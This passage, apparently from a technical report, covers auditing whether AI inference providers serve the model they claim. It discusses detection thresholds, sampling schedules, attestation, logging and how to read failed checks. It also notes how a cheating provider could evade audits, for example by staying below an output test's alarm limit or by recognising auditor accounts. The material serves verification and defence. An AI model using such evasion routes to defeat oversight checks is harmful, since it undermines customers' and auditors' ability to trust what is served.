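One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the reference model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the served model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of decisions when the server used 16-bit weights, 1.7% when it used 8-bit weights, and 11% when a model with 8 billion weights answered instead. The auditor flags a response if the distance exceeds such a limit at too many of its decisions.

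The thresholds in this table are strict, with an estimated false-alarm rate below one in 100,000. The ranges cover three sets of test questions.

| Claimed model | 8-bit copies flagged | Smaller models flagged | Throughput lost to logging | Proof time compared with inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% | 0.3% | 400 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% | 0.3% | 400 times |
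| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0–5.0% | Not tested | 0.9% | 900 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0–10.3% | Not tested | 1.0% | 800 times |

Under the proposed schedule, the auditor checks 3,000 responses a day, and the provider fails that day if the auditor flags more than three. At the estimated false-alarm rate, an honest provider fails on fewer than one day in ten million. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor has only a 1% chance of detecting each one it checks, the provider fails on at least 30% of days and is very unlikely to go a month without failing.

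That guarantee does not cover a provider that cheats on 1% of requests, as in the running example. If the provider uses a smaller model and the check flags 42% of that model's replies, 3,000 audits still catch it on about 99.9% of days. If it uses an 8-bit copy and the check flags 1.3% of the copy's replies, it gets more than three flags on fewer than one day in a thousand. If an exact check confirmed each flag, one flag would be enough, and the daily chance of catching the provider would rise to about 32%.

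The false-alarm rate is the least certain figure. The auditor flagged none of the honest responses to the thousands of requests in the experiments, and the estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the most extreme of those responses. Three thousand honest responses with no false alarms would rule out only rates above about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, an honest provider would fail on about one day in three.

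The proof step still relies on trusted hardware as well as cryptography. In the prototype, a TEE on an ordinary processor recomputes the scores, so the auditor has to trust the chip's maker for the audited responses, though the provider can serve customers on any GPU. Each audit takes 400 times as long as inference, so 3,000 audits take as long as serving 1.2 million requests. That is negligible for a provider with a billion requests a day, but it is longer than the provider in the example would spend serving all its million requests.

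The design assumes the provider wants to save money. The argument is that such a provider can't gain by recording false scores, because computing scores closer to the real model's would mean running a better model. This doesn't apply to an intruder, or to a provider that would pay extra to give customers a different model. The server also draws its own random seed, so a provider could try several and keep the reply it prefers.

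Keeping the auditor hidden gets harder over time. Once an auditor reveals itself, the provider can recognise its account, so 3,000 audits a day would need a constant supply of new accounts or the help of many real customers.

### Combining cheap and costly evidence

A provider can attest every response and prove a sample. Attestation slows a well-configured server by a few percent, and 300 proofs a day would add about 2%. Responses without a valid report are easy to spot right away, so the proofs mainly have to catch responses whose reports look valid but are false. Suppose an attacker has extracted the chip key of one server in a hundred and runs other weights on it. Every report passes, but about 1% of the responses are bad. 300 proofs would catch at least one of them with 95% probability, because the proof doesn't rely on the hardware and the stolen key can't help the attacker pass it.

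The attested program can also sign each log entry, which gives the auditor the commitments it needs before the sample is drawn. But the attestation and the proof must cover the same computation, so an exact proof of an integer model doesn't work for an attested server that uses floating point.

Alternatively, the auditor can start with output tests that take little compute and re-run logged responses only when a test raises an alarm. This works well for large or sudden changes, but it would rarely detect the substitution in the running example. A 200-request test would receive about two substituted replies, and API-TAIL, the output test most sensitive to partial substitution, raises an alarm only after at least five suspicious ones. A provider that knew this limit could stay below it, so the auditor should also re-run some responses on days without an alarm.

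Whether to check a proof before or after using an answer can also depend on the stakes. South and colleagues propose "predict, then prove", in which the customer gets the answer at once and the proof later. For high-risk uses, they allow for checking a proof of every answer before anyone acts on it. A hospital might accept that delay for a treatment decision but not for drafting letters.

### What to log and for how long

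To prove or re-run a response later, the provider needs the full prompt (including any hidden instructions), the reply, the random seed, the sampling settings and the weight commitment in force at the time. Gong and colleagues note that a provider can prove a selected response either from saved intermediate values or by re-running a deterministic computation. An integer model's computation is deterministic, so saving the inputs is enough. With a floating-point model, the provider must also log either the batch size and software version, for an exact re-run, or the scores, for a test like *IMMACULATE*'s.

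At 1 KB of scores per token and 500 tokens per response, a million responses a day produce 500 GB of scores daily, or 15 TB a month. Their hashes take up 32 MB a day, less than 12 GB a year. The provider can keep the hashes for years and delete the detailed records soon after each draw, except those for the selected responses, which it has to keep until any dispute ends. It also has to keep retired versions of the weights for as long as anyone may ask for a re-run.

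Drawing the sample early lets the provider delete details early, but they will be gone if a customer becomes suspicious months later. Customers who expect disputes can keep their own prompts, replies and signed receipts.

Keeping only hashes may also be best for customers who don't want the provider to store their text. Several providers offer "zero data retention", a promise to keep no prompts or replies. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, notes that customers have no evidence that the software enforces this promise. After the leaks that Dragos uncovered in November, OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. An audit log of readable prompts could also be stolen. If the provider stores only hashes, the customer can supply the text when the auditor selects a response, and the provider can check it against the hash.

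Hidden auditors avoid the privacy problem because they write their own prompts, but those prompts may not resemble what customers ask. *OATH* covers real traffic and shows the auditor only hashes and proofs, though it also reveals broad statistics about the customers, which its fairness test needs.

### What a failed check shows

A failed check could mean fraud, a bug or numerical noise, and the auditor should decide beforehand how to tell them apart. The first step is to check the signatures. In *OATH*, a customer who wants to discredit the provider might send the auditor a false hash. Each side signs what it sends and the other keeps the signature, so either can show who changed the record.

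If the record is genuine, an exact re-run with the committed weights and the logged conditions usually separates the remaining explanations.

| Cause | Result of an exact re-run | Pattern to expect across failures |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical noise | The committed weights reproduce the reply | Scattered, at the rate that honest tests predict |
| Bug | They reproduce it only with the faulty software | Concentrated on one chip type, software version or group of servers |
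| Substitution | Only other weights reproduce it | May follow load, price or type of customer |

A substitution can be accidental, for example when a routing error sends requests to the wrong weights. The re-run can establish which weights produced the reply, but finding out why they were on the server takes internal records and interviews.

Random checks would also help honest providers find bugs. The routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. If every check of an affected request had failed, 300 random checks a day would have had a 91% chance of catching the fault on the first day.

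A missing record or refused proof has to count as a failure unless the provider reported an outage before the draw. In the example, about three of the 300 selected responses are bad. If the auditor excused 1% of the selected responses as lost or unprovable, the provider could lose exactly those three. The rule is fair only if honest proofs almost never fail. Song aims for at most one failure in about a million responses, or one in nearly ten years at 300 proofs a day.

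One confirmed failure in 300 also leaves the scale of the problem uncertain, since it is consistent with anything from about 80 to 18,000 bad responses among the day's million. The auditor should next check a larger random sample and every logged response from the same server around the same time.
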